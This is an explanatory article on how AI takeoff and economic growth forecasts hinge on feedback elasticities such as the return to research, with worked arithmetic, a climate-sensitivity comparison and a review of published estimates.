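# How AI takeoff and economic forecasts depend on feedback parameters that nobody has measured, and how to test them

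## What the models forecast and what a feedback parameter is

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations, usually run as a computer simulation, that projects how fast AI systems will improve as they do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing a small share of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it, or to surpassing people at it. A shorter period means a faster takeoff.

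Some forecasters use these models, and related economic models, to predict how fast AI capability will grow when AI helps to produce it. Others use them to predict how that growth will affect economic output, wages and employment. The two questions overlap because a richer economy can buy more computer chips, and more chips lead to better AI.

The models' forecasts vary enormously. Even when the equations stay the same, a modest change in one parameter can change the forecast from progress that fizzles out to explosive progress. Most of the parameters that can do this are elasticities.

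### Stocks, flows and elasticities

All these models share two kinds of variable, stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment and carries over to the next, like the balance of a savings account. A flow is an amount per year that adds to the stock, like the interest. The account also has a feedback loop, because the bank calculates the interest from the balance and then adds it to the balance. In a model of AI progress, the level of technology is the stock, and the improvements researchers make each year are the flow.

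An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If the elasticity is 0.5, 1 per cent more input raises output by about 0.5 per cent.

At a fixed interest rate of 5 per cent, £1,000 earns £50 and £1,010 earns £50.50. A 1 per cent larger balance earns 1 per cent more interest, so the elasticity of interest with respect to the balance is 1. The balance grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If the bank instead gives large savers a worse rate, so that the elasticity is 0.5, a customer whose balance quadruples earns only twice the interest, and her percentage growth rate halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, she would earn eight times the interest. Her growth rate would double, and it would keep rising even without further deposits.

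The elasticity of interest with respect to the balance is a feedback parameter, an elasticity that sets how strongly a model's output affects its own later growth. The customer's salary also affects her balance if she saves part of it, but her balance doesn't affect her salary, so the two don't form a feedback loop. Models of AI progress have several feedback loops, and their combined strength has a tipping point at 1, as in the savings account. Above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress speeds up even though outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power have stopped growing.

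### The law of idea production

Most models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology (a stock), dA/dt is what research adds to it per year (a flow), L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that fixes the units. Many papers write the exponent on A as φ, so that φ = 1 − β.

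*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of performance. As a simple measure, the paper uses the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on its basic task of predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold on this measure. The paper adds that a fuller measure would also cover what models can do in practice and allow for algorithms that help more at one scale than at another.

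The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication of effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many improvements per year. But teams working at the same time often pursue the same idea, so economists usually expect a lower value. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the number of improvements per year by about 41 per cent.

The exponent β (beta) captures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is zero, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is positive, the same number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage gain each year. For example, if β and λ are both 0.5, the growth rate has halved by the time technology has improved fourfold, and restoring the original rate requires four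 times as many researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that β has been well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where growth has depended on an ever larger research effort.

While people do all the research, λ determines how much progress a company gets from hiring more researchers. It is outside the feedback loop because better algorithms do not by themselves add researchers. Once AI systems do part of the research, a higher A means more or better AI researchers, so λ becomes a feedback parameter.

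This makes it difficult to estimate from historical data, which come almost entirely from human research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments can be combined into one quantity, called research effort. This lets them use past data on human inputs to predict what AI inputs will do. The assumption may be reasonable, but their results depend heavily on it.

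### The families of model

Growth-theory models of AI research add so few relations to Jones's equation that an economist can solve them on paper. The solution is a condition on the elasticities and doesn't include dates. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to algorithms. They then extend the model so that AI also raises economic output, or the revenue of a single AI company, which pays for more chips and data. This adds five more elasticities to estimate. They also separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy, because the narrow ones could accelerate while economic output does not.

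Large simulations give up that simplicity to include more detail, and they produce dates. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, runs in time steps. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three production functions, which are formulas for calculating output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each uses capital, labour, general productivity, the current level of automation and "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that run on it. The results determine the capital, computing power and automation available in the next step. Davidson mainly wanted to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

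*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, draws more on standard economics. One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the last turns automation into output, part of which is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical planner chooses saving and investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this set-up to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, but it means that the simulated investment is what a well-informed planner would want, and real companies may invest differently. *GATE* covers two extreme cases for workers whom AI displaces. In one, they all move smoothly to tasks that AI cannot yet do, and in the other, they all leave the labour force for good.

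The AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, simulates the automation of AI research, first of coding and then of research judgement, up to AI that far exceeds human ability. It takes the growth of computing power as given, so an economic boom caused by AI does not feed back into that growth.

Macroeconomic models of automation start instead with the whole economy. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out under what conditions automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. Davidson drew on their work for his simulation.

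Other researchers study automation with system dynamics, a method for simulating anything made up of stocks, flows, feedback loops and time delays. Jay Forrester created it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1950s. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, he had begun his career in a laboratory that developed feedback controls for military equipment. His 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics* applied the same thinking to companies. IEEE's *System Dynamics* explains that he borrowed from electrical circuits, treating stocks like capacitors and flows like currents. A simulation of automation might treat jobs and machines as stocks, hiring and layoffs as flows, and the time people need to retrain as a delay.

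Each model's builder must decide which variables the equations determine and which are supplied from outside. Ford (2019), in a glossary of system dynamics, points out that no real system is completely closed to outside influences, so every model needs some outside variables. But a variable supplied from outside cannot be part of a feedback loop, because nothing in the model changes it. In Davidson's model, for instance, general productivity follows a preset path, so his results omit any effect AI might have on productivity through that channel. Leaving out a loop amounts to setting its strength to zero. That is also a guess about a feedback parameter, and it is easy to overlook because no number appears for it.

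### Three senses of "unmeasured"

People who complain that nobody has measured the feedback parameters can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Some quantities have never been estimated from data. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in each input, weighted by how much AI companies spend on it. One input is inference compute for research, the computing power used to run finished AI models as research assistants. This input represents AI's own labour in the calculation, but they found no data on its share of spending. Until companies publish the figure, forecasters have to use judgement to choose both a value and a range around it.

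**Some parameters are estimated only through a proxy.** For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but warn that the number of researchers may not have grown at the same rate. This affects estimates of the return to research, which can be calculated by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. If sales teams grew faster than research teams, staff numbers overstate the growth of research effort, and the estimated return is too low. A modeller who knows this can identify the direction of the forecast's bias, even without knowing its size.

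**Some parameters have been estimated, but the range of plausible values includes the tipping point.** One example is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ between research labour and experimental computing power is below 1, a shortage of chips for experiments will hold back even an unlimited supply of AI researchers, whereas if it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for the shortage. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of the two inputs. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive, so σ could still be above or below 1. A more precise estimate would help a forecaster only if it showed which, and a much wider range would cause less trouble if it lay entirely on one side of the tipping point.

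### AI's part in AI research in late 2026

These gaps mattered less when AI did little of the research. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's main estimate, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the share as about 80 per cent. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic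 in October 2026* (2026).

Even if the figure of 1.9 is accurate, it is a speed-up and not a feedback parameter. To get an elasticity from it, a modeller would need to know how much AI capability rose over the period and how much that rise would have sped up progress if staff and chips had stayed the same.

In the same investigation, according to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Most of that gain did not show up in the benchmark. The employees may have overestimated it, which is easy to do in an informal poll. Duplicated work and the difficulty of finding new ideas could have offset much of it, or staff may have had to wait for chips to run their experiments. Timing probably explains part of the gap too, because the best model was new and the 1.9 figure covers a whole year. These explanations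 imply different elasticities. If timing explains most of the gap, progress should soon speed up, whereas a shortage of chips could keep it near the present rate.

Anthropic has already made one formal decision based on expected progress. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an amendment to its share prospectus filed on 10 November, the company declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, in the safety documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

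## Writing down the loops and finding the tipping point

A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. The chip industry has long had one, since engineers design better chips with software that runs on existing chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions that example and describes the loop in AI research, in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and the larger workforce builds still better systems. A shortage of training data, or of computing power for experiments, could slow this loop. To find out whether progress would accelerate anyway, a modeller has to quantify each link and combine the numbers correctly.

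### Drawing the graph

Cunningham and colleagues do this with a diagram. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first is an input to the production of the second. Every arrow has an elasticity. The diagram shows the stock A (the level of algorithmic efficiency) separately from the flow dA/dt (the yearly improvement), and uses a different kind of arrow to show the flow accumulating in the stock. This lets a reader turn the diagram back into equations without guessing.

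In their baseline diagram, two paths lead from A to dA/dt. The direct path represents how past discoveries affect the difficulty of making new ones. The other runs from A to the capabilities of AI models, C, and then to dA/dt. Since dA/dt adds to A, each path closes into a loop.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by 2 per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.3 per cent. The efficiency gain then raises the yearly improvement by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 per cent by way of capabilities. Suppose also that the direct path has an elasticity of 0.5. For small changes the percentages add, so the full effect is 1.1 per cent. That sum is the total elasticity, E:

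E = a + b × c

Here a is the elasticity of the yearly improvement with respect to A, with capabilities held fixed, b is the elasticity of the yearly improvement with respect to C, and c is the elasticity of C with respect to A. If E is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining. Neither loop in the example reaches 1 by itself, so a modeller who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that progress must slow down.

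There is no agreed unit for AI capability, but the method doesn't need one, because the unit cancels when b is multiplied by c. If a modeller squares every capability score, c doubles from 2 to 4 and b halves from 0.3 to 0.15, so their product is still 0.6. Both must refer to the same scale, though, and multiplying b from a study of one benchmark by c from a study of another may give a meaningless result. Cunningham and colleagues use a single index throughout their calibration. They estimate c on that index and then calculate how strongly research effort would have to respond to capability for the model to tip (about 15 per cent more effort per point on the index).

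Their baseline diagram already includes human researchers, and a fuller version adds data and computing power for experiments and inference. As long as these inputs come from outside the model, they add arrows but no loops, so the formula for E stays the same. However, a shortage of any of them can lower b or c. If a hundred AI researchers share too few chips, making the researchers smarter speeds up research less than it otherwise would.

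Eth and Davidson (2025) deliberately leave some loops out of the software-only diagram in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They first draw today's AI industry, with human researchers improving software on one branch and more spending and better chips adding computing power on another. Then they delete the hardware branch and replace the researchers with AI systems, so the remaining branch becomes a loop. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in this reduced diagram. If the reduced diagram passes the test, adding helpful hardware loops can only strengthen the result, but if it fails, the full system could still accelerate.

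That gap may be large. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent. It gives about 65 per cent for the loop through better chip technology and 80 per cent for the one through producing more chips. These are judgements backed by qualitative argument, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. Models with several accumulating stocks, including those where a richer economy buys more chips, need a more general version of the sum. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) provide one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

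### Three regimes

When the total elasticity is constant and outside inputs stay fixed, the whole model shrinks to one line:

dA/dt = k A^E

The constant k sets the initial speed. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k A^(E−1), and the sign of E − 1 determines whether that rate rises, falls or stays constant as A grows.

If E is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues call this fizzling out, though the term can mislead because A never stops growing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that A grows linearly when E = 0 and with the square of time when E = ½. Both are slower than any exponential in the long run, but either could still take AI far past its present level.

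If E is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. Economists call this a knife-edge case because growth stops being exponential if E changes even slightly.

If E is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. In this equation it rises so quickly that A reaches infinity at a definite date. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that most of the other papers use for the returns to research, which is a different quantity.)

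All this assumes that nobody adds researchers or chips. But AI companies have been adding both, and growing inputs can keep progress steady, or speed it up for a while, even when E is well below 1. So forecasters need to know how fast the inputs grew before they can conclude that E was 1 from a straight line on a logarithmic chart of past progress, or that E has passed 1 from an upward bend.

### What full automation does to Jones's equation

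The same test applies to Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, only the direct path exists, so E is 1 − β. Since β is positive in practice, progress slows.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let K be the computing power that runs them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour equals computing power times efficiency:

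L = K × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With K fixed, the total elasticity is now 1 + λ − β. The same total follows from the graph, where automation adds a path from A to L, with an elasticity of 1, and from L to dA/dt, with an elasticity of λ. This path adds a loop of strength λ to the direct loop of strength 1 − β.

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the return to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. To see why, suppose research input grows at a steady rate. Efficiency can also grow steadily only if the help from extra researchers, λ times the growth rate of input, exactly offsets the rising difficulty of ideas, β times the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency must then grow λ/β times as fast as research input. Eth and Davidson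 say that progress accelerates if software improves faster than the research effort behind it has to grow.

In the earlier example, with λ and β both at 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology halved the growth rate, and restoring it took four times as many researchers. Under full automation, a fourfold improvement in efficiency lets the same chips run four times as many AI researchers, so the growth rate stays constant, as expected when r is 1.

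The values of r and E always pass 1 together, but they are not interchangeable, because E = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and E is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is again 1.2 but E is only 1.05, which implies a much gentler acceleration. A modeller can use a published value of r to determine which side of the tipping point the model is on, but she also needs λ or β to work out the speed.

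Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a slightly richer equation, in which research also needs a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. An exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra research labour helps when experiments don't expand with it. The strength of the new loop falls from λ to λα, and the condition becomes λα > β. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and α at 0.5, E drops from 1.1 to 0.8, and a model that would have accelerated slows down instead. (The equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing power. A lower value would make the shortage of experiments bite harder as AI labour grew.)

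Partial automation weakens the loop in a similar way. While people still do some of the work, making AI 1 per cent more efficient adds less than 1 per cent to total research labour. If it adds s per cent, E is 1 − β + λs. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, s has to exceed about 0.83 before progress can accelerate by itself, so the tipping point comes shortly before full automation. If r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough to reach the tipping point.

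The step L = K × A also assumes that training and running AI models become more efficient at the same pace. Cunningham and colleagues measure A by the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Eth and Davidson judge that the two kinds of efficiency have improved at roughly the same pace, doubling about every six months. If the rates diverged, A would need to be split into two variables. Ord notes that in this equation AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since real AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

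### A worked example

The following figures illustrate how much the exact value of E matters. They are original arithmetic and come from no published forecast. Let A start at 1 and let k be ln 3, or about 1.10, so that efficiency would triple in a year if the starting growth rate continued. Cunningham and colleagues also use yearly tripling in their calibration.

| Total elasticity E | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 5 years | Years until A becomes infinite |
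|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8-fold | about 80-fold | never |
| 1 | 3-fold | 243-fold | never |
| 1.05 | 3.1-fold | about 615-fold | about 18 |
| 1.1 | 3.2-fold | about 2,900-fold | about 9 |
| 1.5 | 4.9-fold | already infinite | about 1.8 |

After one year, the forecasts for 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only 13 per cent. Measurements of algorithmic progress are far too imprecise to detect that difference. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates that range at least from threefold to tenfold a year. After five years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 36. Either value could fit a year of data, so a modeller could choose the wrong one and not discover the mistake until much later.

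The gap widens because the error in E compounds. The growth rate is k A^(E−1), so an extra 0.1 in E multiplies it by A^0.1. That makes no difference at the start, when A is 1. By the time efficiency has improved a thousandfold, the extra 0.1 doubles the growth rate, and the faster growth raises A further. Near the tipping point, an error of 0.01 changes the five-year forecast by about 17 per cent and nearly doubles the ten-year one.

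Far below the tipping point, the same error has little effect. Raising E from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the five-year forecast from 9.5-fold to 11.4-fold. Errors in the initial speed, k, also matter less. If E is 1, setting k 10 per cent too high makes the five-year forecast 1.7 times too large, whereas setting E 10 per cent too high makes it 12 times too large. So a forecaster with limited time should focus on estimating E if her estimate is anywhere near 1.

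The last column of the table comes from adding up waiting times. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by the current speed, k A^E. When E is above 1, the speed rises quickly enough for the total waiting time to stay finite however high A goes, and the sum is

blow-up time = 1 / (k(E − 1))

In Forethought's model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the previous one, or equivalently 2^(1−E). At an E of 1.1, the first doubling takes a little over seven months and each later one takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 9.1 years in total, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1. At an E of 0.9, each doubling takes about 7 per cent more time than the last, and the total time grows without limit.

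### Why the acceleration would end

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes A would really become infinite at the blow-up time. Physicists treat an infinity in a model as a sign that some effect missing from the equations must take over before that point, and he recommends doing the same here. The equation could still be useful, because growth is so fast just before the blow-up time that a model that fits only briefly might fit over an enormous range of capabilities. Ord also shows that the infinity depends on the form of the equation and on ignoring the time each trip around the loop takes.

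One likely missing effect is that the elasticities themselves change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce what they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. A ninefold improvement in that process cuts the total computing power needed from 2 units to 1.11, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Even if the process needed no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. After the ninefold improvement, the elasticity of overall efficiency to further improvements in that process has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, and the loop that depended on it has almost disappeared. The spurt then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

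Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its efficiency.

Forethought's simulation lowers r by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency, until r reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve. Forethought puts the initial r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and guesses that the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first AI that can do all AI research. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, so acceleration ends well before software reaches the limit. With an initial r of 1.2 and a limit ten orders of magnitude away, r falls to 1 after five or six of the 33 doublings, when software is about 45 times as efficient. Progress then continues at a slowing pace. Forethought chose this straight-line decline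 for convenience and acknowledges that it could be too aggressive or too conservative.

So a value of E above 1 today means only that progress would accelerate from here. To forecast how far it would go, the modeller must also specify how E changes as A rises, and there is even less evidence about that.

### The precedent in climate science

Climate scientists have a similar problem in estimating climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. By 2007 the range of estimates had barely narrowed in 30 years, despite far better computers and observations. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) traced the difficulty to feedback.

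Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, those cause f² more, and so on. The series adds up to

final warming = 1.2 °C / (1 − f)

Roe and Baker illustrated the consequences with values typical of climate models. They used an average f of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, with errors equally likely in either direction. The formula gives 3.4 °C at the average, 2.5 °C one standard deviation lower and 5.5 °C one standard deviation higher, so the same error in f adds about twice as much warming on the high side as it removes on the low side. *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) uses this feedback model to calculate a 5 per cent chance of less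 than 2.1 °C and a 5 per cent chance of more than 8.6 °C.

Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of individual climate processes would do little to narrow the range of climate sensitivity. Hannart and two colleagues (2009) objected that, within Roe and Baker's own framework, a narrower spread in the feedbacks narrows the spread in climate sensitivity almost proportionally. Roe and Armour replied that the range does shrink but the chance of more than 4.5 °C remains high. On the figures above, halving the standard deviation of f cuts that chance from about 26 per cent to 10 per cent, a worthwhile gain. The lopsidedness of the range is harder to remove. Roe and Armour found that the distance from the median to the top of the range was four times the distance to the bottom, and that roughly halving the uncertainty in f still left it twice as long.

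The comparison with AI is closest when E is below 1 and computing power grows steadily. If the computing power that runs AI researchers grows at a rate g, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λg/(1 − E), which has the same form as the climate formula. An E of 0.8 multiplies λg by 5, but the multiplier is 3.3 if the true value is 0.7 and 10 if it is 0.9. Above the tipping point, the range of possible blow-up times is also lopsided, because E − 1 is in the denominator. An estimate of 1.1, give or take 0.05, puts the blow-up between 6 and 18 years away, with a central value of 9. Reporting only the central value, or an equal margin on either side of it, misrepresents this uncertainty.

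The comparison fails in other ways. When climate feedback is below 1, it amplifies a single push, and then the temperature settles. An AI model with E below 1 never settles, because research keeps adding to the stock. The difference is greater above 1. Roe and Baker describe an f of 1 or more as an unphysical runaway, which enters their calculation only because a bell curve has no upper limit. A climate scientist can therefore discard that part of the curve, but an AI forecaster can't discard values of E above 1, because she is trying to find out whether E is above 1.

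Timing also differs between the climate and AI models. Roe and Armour note that very high warming, if it happened at all, would take thousands of years to develop, so the extreme end of the range matters little for this century's climate. In an AI model above the tipping point, stronger feedback makes the extreme outcome arrive sooner, in 18 years at an E of 1.05 and in less than two years at 1.5.

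## Which feedback parameters have been estimated, and how well

If all the inputs to research combine into one quantity, research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a modeller needs three numbers to find out which side of the tipping point AI research is on. The total elasticity is above 1 exactly when

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, e is the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1 per cent, and c is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If AI does all the research and a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises research effort by 1 per cent, then e × c = 1 and the test becomes r > 1.

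Two further parameters matter. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how fast e falls when the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't. The response of economic output to capability determines the strength of the loops in which richer companies or countries buy more chips. The evidence for these five parameters ranges from a reasonable regression to almost nothing.

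### Returns to research

Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, by the growth rate of research effort, g_R, gives r only if progress has been steady. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of efficiency itself rises or falls at the rate

λ g_R − β g_A

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, g_A / g_R equals r. If its growth has been speeding up, the ratio underestimates r. Suppose r is really 1, with λ and β both at 0.5, while research effort triples every year and the growth rate of efficiency rises by 20 per cent a year. The ratio is then 0.67, and the modeller wrongly predicts that progress will fizzle out.

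The best data come from computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each update improves its play. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play as much, which gave them a detailed record of efficiency. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives their estimate of r as about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly one chance in eight that r is above 1. However, chess programs are very different from language models, and the number of tests reflects both people's ideas and the computing power used to check them.

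For four other kinds of software, the three researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they used the number of publishing authors as a proxy for research effort. They could not check whether the equation fitted because they had only one data point per field. Eth and Davidson list central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. The 90 per cent range for vision is 0.8 to 2.4. If λ is 1 and AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 19 per cent longer than the last at the bottom of that range and 33 per cent less time at the top.

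The vision estimate measures the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much experience a system needs to learn. Neither measures the computing power needed to run a finished model. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate because its data are better.

Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, but acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so averaging the two would count much of the evidence twice.

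*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives an estimate for language models, using published papers as the measure of effort. The central estimate is higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning, and the 90 per cent range is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill don't trust the estimate much, because papers on language processing leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of today's language models that owes a lot to work on computer vision.

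Ho and Whitfill then estimated r for language models from the inputs of a single company, OpenAI. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power a weight of two-thirds, their guess at its share of research spending, and assumed that efficiency tripled every year. The resulting r is about 0.96, just below the tipping point of 1, whereas their previous measure of effort had put it above 1.

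Neither estimate allows for a fixed supply of experiments. If σ is exactly 1 and computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research effort, AI labour has a weight of only one-third, and the value of r needed for progress to accelerate triples. Ho and Whitfill note that all their estimates fall below this higher threshold.

Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone is enough to make the sign of r − 1 unclear. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halves every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Dividing the efficiency growth rates implied by that interval by the growth rate of OpenAI's research effort gives an r between about 0.5 and 1.4. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, r would be 2.

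Better measures could move r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill suspect that staff and computing power have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so counting academic research would lower g_R and raise r. Eth and Davidson argue that efficiency figures leave out improvements that let AI do entirely new things, which also suggests a higher r. Ho and Whitfill reply that if the output that matters is intelligence, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and r would be lower.

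The assumption of steady growth is also becoming harder to defend. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for "internal coding inference", meaning AI models that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use had reached 5 per cent of research spending by the end of that period, research effort would be growing so much faster that the ratio for OpenAI would drop from 0.96 to about 0.7, until any resulting gain in efficiency appeared in the data. This drop could occur without any change in the underlying return to research.

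### The response of research effort to better AI

Cunningham and colleagues consider e the hardest of the three factors to measure. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and treat capability as the exponential of that score. An e of 0.09 then means that each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 9 per cent.

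One way to infer e is from what companies spend. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible moves money between inputs until the last pound buys the same amount of research everywhere. An input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If a company spends 10 per cent of its research budget on running AI researchers, 1 per cent more AI labour raises its research effort by 0.1 per cent. A better model is worth some number of extra copies of the old one, and Cunningham and colleagues use an exponent γ (gamma) for that exchange rate. This gives

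e = γ × S

where S is the share of research spending that goes on inference. They derive a γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 from work published in 2023, by dividing results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

They have no data for S. If it is 5 per cent, e lies between 0.0075 and 0.015, and if it is 40 per cent, between 0.06 and 0.12. OpenAI's statement gives the growth rate of one part of S but not its level. Epoch AI has estimated that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments, but it didn't list AI assistants separately. Even an exact figure for the spending share might show only what the company believed AI labour was worth. A company that can't hire people or obtain chips as fast as it wants can't freely choose the cheapest mix of inputs, and when AI improves every few months,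 its budget may reflect what last year's models could do.

The other source is surveys, which ask people how much more they get done with AI. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a gain of about 4 times for its own staff in the system card (its published safety documentation) for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR investigated Anthropic later that year, employees with access to the best internal model estimated a gain of about 12 times. Cunningham and colleagues find that the estimates are clearly rising but that their size is hard to interpret.

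They nevertheless estimate roughly how much each ECI point adds to productivity, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Estimates from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and one study of early-2025 AI, published that July, found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent. Using METR's survey range instead gives 2 to 4 per cent per point. The calculation is only approximate because it combines the fourfold gain for Mythos Preview with the score for Opus 4.8.

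Even a perfect survey would not measure e, because people's work is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, quadrupling what each researcher gets done raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point instead of 9. Staff have also been using far more inference than before, so part of their gain comes from running more AI, whereas e covers only better AI with the quantity held fixed. People may also overestimate the help they get.

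All those problems make e look too high. Averaging over 16 points lowers the estimate if recent improvements helped more than early ones, which Cunningham and colleagues think likely. Forecasters want the effect of the next point, which could be well above the average since early 2025.

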